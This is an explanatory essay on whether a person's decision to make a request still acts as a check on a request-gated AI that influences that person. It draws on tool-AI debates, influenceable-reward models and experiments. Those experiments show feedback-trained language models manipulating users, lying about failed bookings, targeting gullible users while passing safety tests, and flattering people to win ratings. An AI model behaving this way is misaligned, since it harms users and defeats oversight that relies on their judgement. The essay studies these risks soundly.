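# Human initiation as oversight when an AI system influences the person making the request

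## What a human request is supposed to check

A request-gated system is an AI system that produces output only in response to a person's request. Examples include a chatbot that waits for a typed question and a route planner that stays blank until someone enters a destination. Some proposals for safe AI rely heavily on this property. Everything such a system does starts with a person's decision to make a request, which is called human initiation. This decision serves as a check on the system because the person can decline to ask, ask for something else, or stop.

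People learn from the answers they get, so a check that depends on a person's judgement may weaken if the system being checked helps shape that judgement.

### An adviser that only answers

Suppose a woman called Ruth has $40,000 in savings and uses a chatbot for financial guidance. The chatbot cannot access her bank account, trade, send email or start a conversation, so her money stays where it is until she moves it. Ruth asks whether to pay down her mortgage or invest, and the chatbot compares the two, with estimated returns, and ranks a low-cost index fund first. She changes the time horizon from twenty years to five, gets a different ranking, and closes the window without moving any money.

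*Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. Among Gen Z and millennial adults who had sought advice, the share was about a quarter. About three in ten US adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise with money, and only 3% had "a great deal".

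The survey's finding of low trust in AI doesn't show that people second-guess the answers they get from it. The survey measured what people tell a pollster about AI in general, which may differ from what they do with a particular answer. It also found that trust is a poor guide to use. About eight in ten adults had some confidence in human financial advisers, yet only about a third of those who sought advice went to one. Cost is part of the reason, especially for the young.

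### Tools, oracles and agents

Ruth's adviser is a tool, meaning a system that computes and displays information or plans and leaves acting to the user. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses the word in much the same way, for AI confined to informational work while humans approve and execute every action. (Branwen thinks such systems will lose out to more autonomous ones, which he expects to be more capable and worth more money.)

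The adviser is also an oracle, a system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The term applies regardless of how the system arrives at its answers.

An agent, by contrast, is a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world. Software that traded on Ruth's behalf to raise her balance would be an obvious example. A system that could only produce sentences would also be an agent if it picked them for what they would lead Ruth to do, so one system can be both an oracle and an agent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a design on this distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want a system that honestly forecasts what agents will do and what actions will cause, and they want to rule out one that issues forecasts to bring about some outcome. Either system might output a probability, so a user could not tell them apart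 by the format. Agency may also come in degrees, as LawZero, the research organisation behind the design, holds.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building tools in May 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue a goal and worked on making that goal a good one. Karnofsky objected that it had ignored a safer kind of system, and gave Google Maps as an example.

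Google Maps considers many routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, or ignore the screen and drive another way. Karnofsky generalised this into two instruction sets:

- **Tool:** (1) calculate which action A would score highest on some parameter P, given a data set D; (2) summarise the calculation for the user, including A itself, the outcomes it would probably cause along the way, and other actions that score well.
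- **Agent:** (1) make the same calculation; (2) execute A.

Step 1 is the same for a tool and an agent, so a tool can plan just as well. The safety comes from displaying the plan instead of executing it, which leaves a person to decide whether to act on it. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always make this change, because in most software the calculation is already a separate step.

Karnofsky also made a claim that matters more here, that Google Maps "has no reason to try to 'trick' me". Neither step of the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world. The tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation in how it displays results. He therefore refused to call his proposal an oracle, because in the discussions he had seen, the word usually meant an agent with its own goals, confined and forced to answer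 questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, still classified the proposal as a "non-self-modifying planning" oracle.

An email exchange from the year before gives more of the mechanism. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over several weeks about what they called a "Google Maps AGI", AGI being artificial general intelligence; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supported the institute. Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of pseudocode. Applied to Ruth, it would run as follows. The program turns what she typed into a scoring function U. It goes through a fixed list of possible actions and, for each action a, predicts the outcome f(a, D) from a fixed body of data D. It scores every predicted outcome and keeps the best action:

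a* = argmax over a of U(f(a, D))

The last line of the program reports a* to Ruth, with tools for examining its consequences. As Karnofsky described it, the program then does nothing more unless she adds a constraint or changes her goal, in which case it runs again.

Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on two details of the sketch. First, the program builds U afresh from the user's input for each request, so no goal persists from one request to the next. Second, U scores the outcome of Ruth carrying out an action, not the outcome of her reading about it. A program that scored its own displays, for example by how often users followed them or returned, would look the same to Ruth, but the argument would no longer apply because the program could raise its score through its choice of wording.

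Tallinn was unpersuaded because he thought the prediction function hid most of the hard problems. He listed "giving manipulative answers" among the side effects that a safe design would have to exclude. He also pointed out that someone could easily attach a "master" program that repeatedly queries the system and acts on the replies. The system would still respond only to requests, but the requests would come from the program, with no person deciding anything. Tallinn estimated a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would take Karnofsky's form, have no such side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AGI.

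Karnofsky later became less confident in the idea. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he no longer thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AI risk. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and modern machine learning made it very hard to see how a program reaches its conclusions. He did not abandon the idea, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. Step 2 of the proposal is to give the user a summary of the calculation, but nobody can check the summary against the calculation if the calculation can't be inspected.

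### What a request does

When Ruth types a question, she authorises the adviser to make only one calculation and show one reply. She then decides separately whether to act on the reply. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, gives a deliberately crude example in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and it finds two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool shows people both plans and they choose the second.

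Armstrong then points out that his own example is unrealistic. A real plan would list steps such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, without the label "kill everybody", and the reader could judge it only through the tool's summary. Ruth faces a mild version of this problem whenever she approves a portfolio whose risks she knows from the adviser's own description.

A request also sets the direction of the work. Ruth decides what the money is for, how long she can wait and how much she can bear to lose, and in Karnofsky's sketch the scoring function comes only from the user's decisions. The user also corrects the system through requests, as when a driver sees that the map is leading to the wrong town and enters another destination. Karnofsky accepted that his system would be dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, but he thought it would be safe with a well-intentioned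 one, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks and balances. The design therefore relies on the person, rather than the machine, to have good goals. This simplifies the problem as long as the person's goals stay the same, but if the system's answers change those goals, they also change its next scoring function.

A person can also stop a request-gated system by making no further requests, which leaves it idle. This may be the most robust part of the arrangement, because Ruth doesn't need to understand finance to close the chat window. Armstrong imagines a plan that consists of killing people one at a time. An agent could work through the whole list, whereas people following a tool's instructions would grow suspicious after the second death and stop. But he adds that if the tool rates plans by whether they would succeed, it will give a low rating to plans that people would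 abandon halfway, and the top-rated plans will be ones nobody wants to interrupt. Plans that bring people back to the tool for more feedback would rate well for the same reason. Armstrong assumes a superintelligent planner that takes its users' reactions into account, which is far from Ruth's chatbot. His point is about how plans are scored, though, and it doesn't depend on the tool wanting to keep anyone talking.

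Authorisation, direction and idleness usually arrive together, but some recent products separate them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes assistants called Dots that "find ways to help before you ask". Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) explains that a user can give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill, and it keeps working after she closes the app. The system is therefore no longer idle whenever she is silent. She may also give less direction, because the Dot can suggest the task. Some actions still need her authorisation. A Dot that spots a price cut on a recently bought television can check the shop's price-match policy, but it starts the refund request only once she approves. Tallinn foresaw one source of pressure towards such designs in 2011, when he suggested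 that competing groups would try to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction. Developers can choose to keep a system request-gated, but doing so has a commercial cost.

### The assumption underneath

Ruth's requests can do all this only if her decision to ask is independent enough of the adviser to serve as a judgement on it. Karnofsky comes close to stating this assumption in his emails, where he rests the system's safety on the user's good intentions. He treats those intentions as something the user brings to the first request and still has at the hundredth.

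The word "enough" is needed because full independence would make the adviser pointless. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that an oracle's answers affect the world simply by informing people's decisions. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) goes further and treats this influence as the purpose of consulting an oracle, since people do so to be informed, "and hence moved". If Ruth learns from the adviser that high fees reduce returns, and then asks about cheaper funds, the adviser has changed her request. It has probably also made her a better judge of its later answers.

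So the check can still work when the adviser influences Ruth. But she needs a fair chance of noticing when the adviser goes wrong, and that chance has to come from something other than the adviser, such as a bank statement, a sceptical sister, or a settled idea of what she wants the money for.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five in every hundred of the adviser's recommendations are bad, and that Ruth, who compares them with other sources, rejects four out of five of the bad ones. One bad recommendation in a hundred gets past her. A year later she has stopped using the other sources, and her sense of what a sensible recommendation looks like comes mostly from the adviser. She now rejects only one in five of the bad recommendations, because the mistakes resemble what she has learned to expect. Four in a hundred now get past her, although the adviser is no worse than before. Ruth still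 types every question herself and can still close the window, and a log of her requests might look the same in both years.

The adviser's answers may affect more than what she approves. They may also change what she wants the money for, or leave her with another question each time she is about to stop. None of this requires the adviser to have a goal. Human initiation would survive as a procedure, since a person would still prompt every reply, but it is unclear how much of a check it would provide if the system's own answers help form the decision to ask.

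## How one answer changes the next request

Ruth's second question to the adviser, with the shorter time horizon, came partly from its first answer. Any later reply can likewise change what she knows, wants or worries about, and so shape her next request.

The loop has four steps. Let s be Ruth's state (her beliefs, wants, habits and other sources of advice), and let t number the turns.

1. Her state produces a request: qₜ = R(sₜ).
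2. The system answers it: aₜ = A(qₜ).
3. The answer changes her state, along with everything else that has happened to her, e: sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ).
4. The changed state produces the next request: qₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ₊₁).

Karnofsky assumes that a well-intentioned user stays well-intentioned, which amounts to leaving out step 3. The term e includes her independent sources, such as her bank statements and her sister.

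Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, take this loop from research on media use. People choose what to watch partly based on their interests, and what they watch changes those interests. Someone may therefore keep choosing the same thing because of a settled preference, earlier exposure, or both. Li and colleagues think the same is true of prompts, though they use social media as a guide to what to investigate, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects.

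Small changes in a request can substantially change the answer. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts asking for financial advice, then gave the prompts to GPT-5.2. The model recommended that men hold a larger share of their money in stocks than women. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the model answering identical prompts differently when the researchers added a gender label. If the adviser's answers change how Ruth describes her situation, they also change the advice she gets next.

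The adviser may change too. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that when a chatbot has a memory, the user at interaction 500 is responding to a different chatbot from the one she met at interaction 10, and that her own behaviour helped to shape it. That history can get in the way when she changes her mind. In an experiment reported in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), an assistant wrote a suspension letter instead of the cancellation the user had asked for, because suspension fitted the earlier conversation better. Three-quarters of the people who received the altered letter sent it, including 11 who said their final intention was to cancel.

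In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found evidence of influence in both directions in an extreme group. They analysed 390,447 chat messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. A statistical model in which the chatbot's messages could affect the person's later ones fitted much better than a model in which they could not. People had the stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, but the chatbot's effect on people faded more slowly and was the larger of the two after about two turns. This shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the person writes next, but not that they cause it. The researchers also recruited partly through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the figures are weak evidence about someone like Ruth.

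### What Ruth believes

Changed beliefs can weaken Ruth's authorisation, since she may end up judging recommendations by standards that the adviser gave her.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single AI recommendation changes people's choices. In spring 2024 they asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their allocation. The difference between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the difference between the two portfolios. Four in five people revised, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average.

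People clearly kept some judgement of their own. But the experiment had only one round, and in a second round they would have started from the revised portfolio. Suppose Ruth has 40% of her savings in stocks, the adviser always recommends 80%, and she moves halfway to that figure each time she asks. After three consultations she is at 75%. Although she resisted the adviser every time, the figure she now thinks of as her own comes mostly from the adviser's recommendation.

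### What she wants

A request also gives the system its direction. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition Ruth could get everything she asks for and still lose some control, if the adviser's answers have come to set her goals. (They note that AI can also widen the range of goals a person is able to set, for example by suggesting options she had not thought of.)

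People who ask for financial advice direct it largely by saying how much risk they will accept. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households about this in 2007 and 2009, and 41% of them changed their answer. The researchers then gave 800 of the household profiles to seven language models, varying only the risk answer. Where a household had changed its answer, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.

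No AI adviser had influenced those households, and some of the change was noise or a reaction to the financial crisis. The study is relevant to the loop because it shows how much the next answer changes when the client says she wants something different. On a scale from 0 to 10, one extra point of risk tolerance raised the advised share of stocks by 5 to 8 percentage points. If a year of reading about growth moved Ruth from 5 to 7, the adviser would follow her request by putting very roughly $4,000 to $6,000 more of her $40,000 into stocks.

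Bakshi and colleagues also tested a remedy: having the model ask one clarifying question. When a scripted client then corrected a mistaken answer, the swing in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client confirmed the new answer, the model kept following it. That is sensible, but it wouldn't help here because Ruth now means her 7 and would confirm it.

To find out whether the adviser changed what Ruth wants, someone would have to know what she would have wanted without it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under one system with those under a baseline system, and limiting both the total gap and how fast it grows. The proposal treats changing preferences as natural and targets large or rapid shifts that the system causes. The measured gap depends heavily on the baseline, since Ruth might have wanted different things after a year with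 a human adviser than after a year with no adviser.

### Which options she considers

To correct the adviser, Ruth has to think of something else to ask for. Her original question offered two options, the mortgage and investing. Suppose the adviser replies with three index funds. She asks which has the lowest fees, gets an accurate answer, and asks when to buy. The mortgage has dropped out of the conversation without anyone giving a reason against it.

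*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls the few options that a model returns the "generated set" and points out that a buyer can only choose something she has considered. But including the right option may not be enough. In the theoretical model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an assistant's two-item shortlist always contains the product that suits the buyer best, but comparing the two can still lead her to pick the worse one.

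Users can narrow their own requests. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), people searched several thousand New York events for one they would like to attend, with a chance of winning tickets. Some used ordinary menus and filters, some used a chatbot, and some had both. All the interfaces returned the same list for the same query, but people who had both valued their chosen event about 22% more than people who had only the chatbot. With no menu in view, the chatbot users asked for what they guessed was in the catalogue, searched too narrowly, and tended to pick from the top of the list. This mainly hurt people who were browsing, while those looking for a particular artist or team did just as well with the chatbot. A visible menu seems to protect people who don't already know what to ask for.

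### What it costs to stop

Ruth can close the chat window whenever she likes. What can change is how well she would manage afterwards.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant while they worked on fractions, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, after a session of about 15 minutes, people who had lost the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. The drop was concentrated among those who had mostly asked for answers instead of hints. People chose how to use the assistant, however, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

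A six-point drop at fractions would not trap anybody, but Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe something closer to a trap in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*. They asked ten heavy users to go four working days without language models. Participants postponed some tasks and abandoned others, and one called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some also found colleagues more helpful than the chatbot had been, and felt more ownership of their work. The researchers had picked people for their dependence, so the study shows what stopping can be like for highly dependent users.

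Investors also show signs of relying on ChatGPT. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied markets during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages in 2023, according to a summary by SMU, the Singapore university where they did the work.

Stopping also doesn't halt what earlier requests set in motion. *AIDA* (2026), which matches a registry of AI outages to blockchain trading records, finds that outages delay new trading code while bots already deployed keep trading. If Ruth had used the adviser to set up automatic monthly purchases, the purchases would continue after she stopped asking it anything. Similarly, Chin and colleagues write that someone who has paid a great deal for a system built around one goal may be reluctant to change that goal.

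### What continued use is worth as evidence

Ruth could leave at any time, so her staying seems to be evidence in the adviser's favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people abandon harmful systems than harmless ones. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems are harmful, and users stop using 80% of the harmful ones and, for unrelated reasons, 10% of the harmless ones. That leaves 20 harmful and 810 harmless systems in use. Continued use is therefore good evidence of safety, because a system still in use has a 20 in 830 chance of being harmful, or about 2.4%, down from 10%.

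Now suppose that the harmful systems steer their users, through any of the four routes, so that users abandon only 20% of them. This leaves 80 harmful systems alongside the same 810 harmless ones, so the chance that a system still in use is harmful is 80 in 890, or about 9%. The chance was 10% before anyone had used the systems, so continued use is almost no evidence that a system is harmless.

In general, if h is the share of systems that are harmful, and users abandon a share x of the harmful ones and y of the harmless ones, then

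P(harmful, given continued use) = h(1 − x) / [h(1 − x) + (1 − h)(1 − y)]

When x equals y, this is simply h, and the user's decision to stay carries no information.

A longer record of users deciding to stay doesn't necessarily help. If users made three independent decisions to stay, at the original rates, the chance of harm would fall to about 0.1%, but with steering it would still be about 7%. The decisions are also unlikely to be independent, because each follows another round of the adviser's answers.

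Satisfaction surveys may not reveal an AI's influence on its users. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a 2026 study of personalised AI advice, found that personalisation changed what people did but did not detectably change how they rated the AI, except that those whose advice drew on their personal context felt more influenced by it.

The formula does not depend on what a system is trying to do. Training can push a system towards keeping its users, but x would fall just as far if the system were simply wrong in a way its users had learned to find normal. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* reports that many human advisers who recommend frequent trading and expensive funds sincerely believe in them, and invest their own money in much the same way, so a client who looked only for bad motives would have missed the problem. Foerster, in *Retail Financial Advice*, reports that Canadian advisers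 led their clients to take more risk, and that an adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's.

Good advice changes requests as well. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's advice over their lives, and found that most would end up closer to standard financial guidance, with larger savings buffers and more diversified funds. Someone who had learned why those things matter would ask different questions the following year. Suppose that such users abandon 90% of harmful systems and only 5% of harmless ones:

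| Users | Harmful systems still in use | Harmless systems still in use | Chance that a system in use is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Steered by harmful systems | 80 | 810 | 9.0% |
| Better informed | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

For the better-informed users, continued use is stronger evidence of safety than it was at the start, even though the systems' answers have influenced them too. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the influence made people better or worse at telling harmful systems from harmless ones, which is hard to see from usage figures. Out of 1,000 systems, 830 stay in use at the original rates, 865 when users are better informed and 890 when harmful systems steer them. A company that tracked only retention would record a larger improvement from steering than from better information.

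## Training that rewards changing the user

A company can train its system on how many users stay, or on a quicker sign of approval such as a thumbs-up. Karnofsky's argument for tools doesn't cover a system trained this way, because the system's score depends on how users react to its answers.

Suppose the company behind Ruth's adviser asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people approved of. Ruth's rating depends on what she believes and wants when she gives it, and the adviser's answers affect both. An answer can therefore score well because it suits Ruth as she is, or because it has made her easier to please. The training procedure rewards both equally, so it contains an influence incentive: a higher score for changing the user. Nobody has to intend this, and the adviser still waits for her to ask. (Whether the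 training process itself counts as an agent is a separate question.)

### A model of a user who changes

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that what they want never changes.

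Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- a set S of states of the outside world, such as the balance of Ruth's account
- a set Θ of cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ includes anything in the person that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and mood
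- a set A of actions, such as the answers the adviser could give
- a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together
- a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each cognitive state

The transition function covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change either. The same step can also get several scores, because each cognitive state has its own reward function. For example, a cautious Ruth and a bolder Ruth would rate a portfolio of 80% stocks differently. The instruction "maximise the total reward" is therefore incomplete until someone decides which cognitive state's reward function to use for each step.

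Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on that decision with the example of Bob. At each step a system can either show Bob conspiracy content, which leaves him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score these actions as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
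| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob always wants to see it.

One apparently fair rule is to score each step by the view Bob holds at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

total = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Bob starts in his natural state, so the first piece of conspiracy content scores −100 points. From then on he is a conspiracy theorist, and each further piece scores 100. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy content every time scores −100 + 100(H − 1) in total, and doing nothing scores 10H.

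| Number of steps | Do nothing | Influence at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy turns Bob into someone he did not want to become. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to this rule, because each click reflects the user's view at that moment.

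A defender of the rule could argue that Bob is better off because 800 is more than 100, but Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the scores assumes a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which is contested. The scores would also be open to strategic voting. If natural Bob knew the scores would be added, he could rate the first step at −1,000 to block it over ten steps. Influenced Bob could then raise his ratings in response, and the contest would never settle.

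If every step is scored by Bob's initial view, changing him no longer changes how anything is scored, but the system can lock in the state he starts in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn what he wants, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content forever, and to change him back if he somehow returns to his natural state. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because influenced Bob would say that he wants to stay as he is.

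Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can even reward it for changing those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant scored by that ambition would get him to write poetry and keep him writing, even though he would rate every step at −10 once he became a poet.

### How far ahead training looks

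The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Influencing Bob did not increase the total reward over one or two steps, so an obvious precaution is to keep the horizon short.

A short training horizon does help in some ways. A system trained on single replies cannot learn a plan that needs twenty, and it has less time to make up for any reward it loses by changing someone. Carroll and colleagues study long horizons in a simplified setting with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back after the change. They prove that if the best long-run average reward without the change is lower than the average available after it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. This is because the loss happens once, while the gain accumulates. Even if changing someone lost 1,000 points and gained only one point per step, the gain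 would make up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

But a short horizon can also hide the later downsides of influence. Clickbait wins a click now but makes the user trust the site less later, so a system scored only on the next click will choose it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon could make slower strategies possible, such as building an addictive habit, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every influence incentive. A short horizon also doesn't help a user who has already changed. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist today, a system that looks one step ahead scores +100 for continuing to influence him and −100 for stopping.

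The timing of the rating also matters, because Ruth rates an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed her. If Bob gave his score after seeing the conspiracy content, he would give it +100, compared with +10 for doing nothing, so training on even a single step would favor influencing him. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, can resemble this case. Flattery and a confident tone can then raise the score, even though training optimizes for only one reply at a time.

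### Eight ways to decide whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each a different answer to the question of whose view should score the system.

| Objective | Whose view scores the steps | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His view at each step | Influenced, over three or more steps | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final | His view at the end | Influenced, even over one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
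| Initial | His view at the start | Left alone if he starts natural, kept influenced if not | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | The views he would have had without the system | Left alone | Gives up on improving his views beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | His view at each step, with any change to the natural course of his views forbidden | Left alone | May permit little except inaction |
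| Myopic | His current view, one step ahead | Left alone if natural, kept influenced if not | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One view that the designers choose as correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every view he could come to hold | Left alone | May permit only inaction |

The last objective, ParetoUD, lets the system act only if every possible Bob would rate its policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one Bob without making it worse for another. This protects Bob, but it would rule out a lot of help, because people often come to value something they first resisted.

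Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates the nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10, but energetic Diana rates the nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. These are exactly Bob's numbers. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, yet no rule that looks only at the numbers can do both. A designer has to bring in a judgement about which changes are good for people, or else accept a system that seldom does anything. (Some would say the trainer should leave Diana alone too, since she has asked for no nudges.)

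For Ruth, the equivalent judgement is whether her move from 5 to 7 on a risk tolerance scale means she has learned something about investing or the adviser has worn down her caution. Her ratings could change in the same way in either case.

### What language models learned from ratings

These examples show which policies would score best, but not whether training would find them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round they collected conversations and retrained the model, using the best-rated ones as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. They used about 128,000 different conversation openings, and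 conversations lasted one or two turns.

The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings. In therapy-style conversations, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

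The fourth setting is the closest to Bob's. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It therefore raised its score by changing what users did between messages. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that every user enjoys the harmful choice.

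They then dropped the assumption that all users reward bad behaviour. In the therapy setting, they made as few as 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background descriptions of them as gullible or overdependent, but the result held even when the descriptions left out those traits. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity. An average over all users would also hide the problem, because 98 in every 100 conversations would look fine.

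The attempted fixes worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when it was three-quarters of the training data. The added data did raise the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

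The experiment involved no real users and used models that are small by today's standards, the largest having 27 billion parameters. It shows that models can learn these strategies when ratings reward them, but not how often real ratings do. It also provides little evidence about slow influence. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps.

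### Evidence from real ratings

Developers have since trained models on reactions from the public. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a third reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

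The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and its safety scores fell too. People often left hearts when ending a conversation, and a model trained too heavily on hearts kept closing its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!". That is a crude way to win approval, and the extra hearts aren't evidence that anyone's beliefs or wants changed.

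Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted retention. When hearts made up a ten-point larger share of a user's first-day feedback measure, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Han and colleagues also list other signals developers could use, such as whether someone continues the conversation or comes back the next day. Training on those signals would undermine human initiation. If Ruth stopped asking, her silence would count as a failure in the training data, and the next version would do more of whatever had kept other people asking. The paper warns that retention is hard to predict from individual replies, which may limit this kind of training in practice.

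In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes in the update had weakened its primary reward signal. Before a release, OpenAI also ran tests on a small share of users and looked at the same kind of ratings, among other measures. Such a test is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to win ratings, because that model will do well on it.

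In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This longer horizon should penalise flattery that people grow tired of, as it does clickbait, but it could also reward slowly changing people in ways they come to like.

Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media readers. In one version of the sales task, the trained model's win rate against the original rose by about 6 percentage points, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The change was larger in social media posts, where one model's win rate rose by 7.5 points and its rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. These increases occurred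 even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The other model also won more readers, but its disinformation fell. When El and Zou tested one of the sales models on real people, its gain in persuasiveness carried over, with participants preferring its pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

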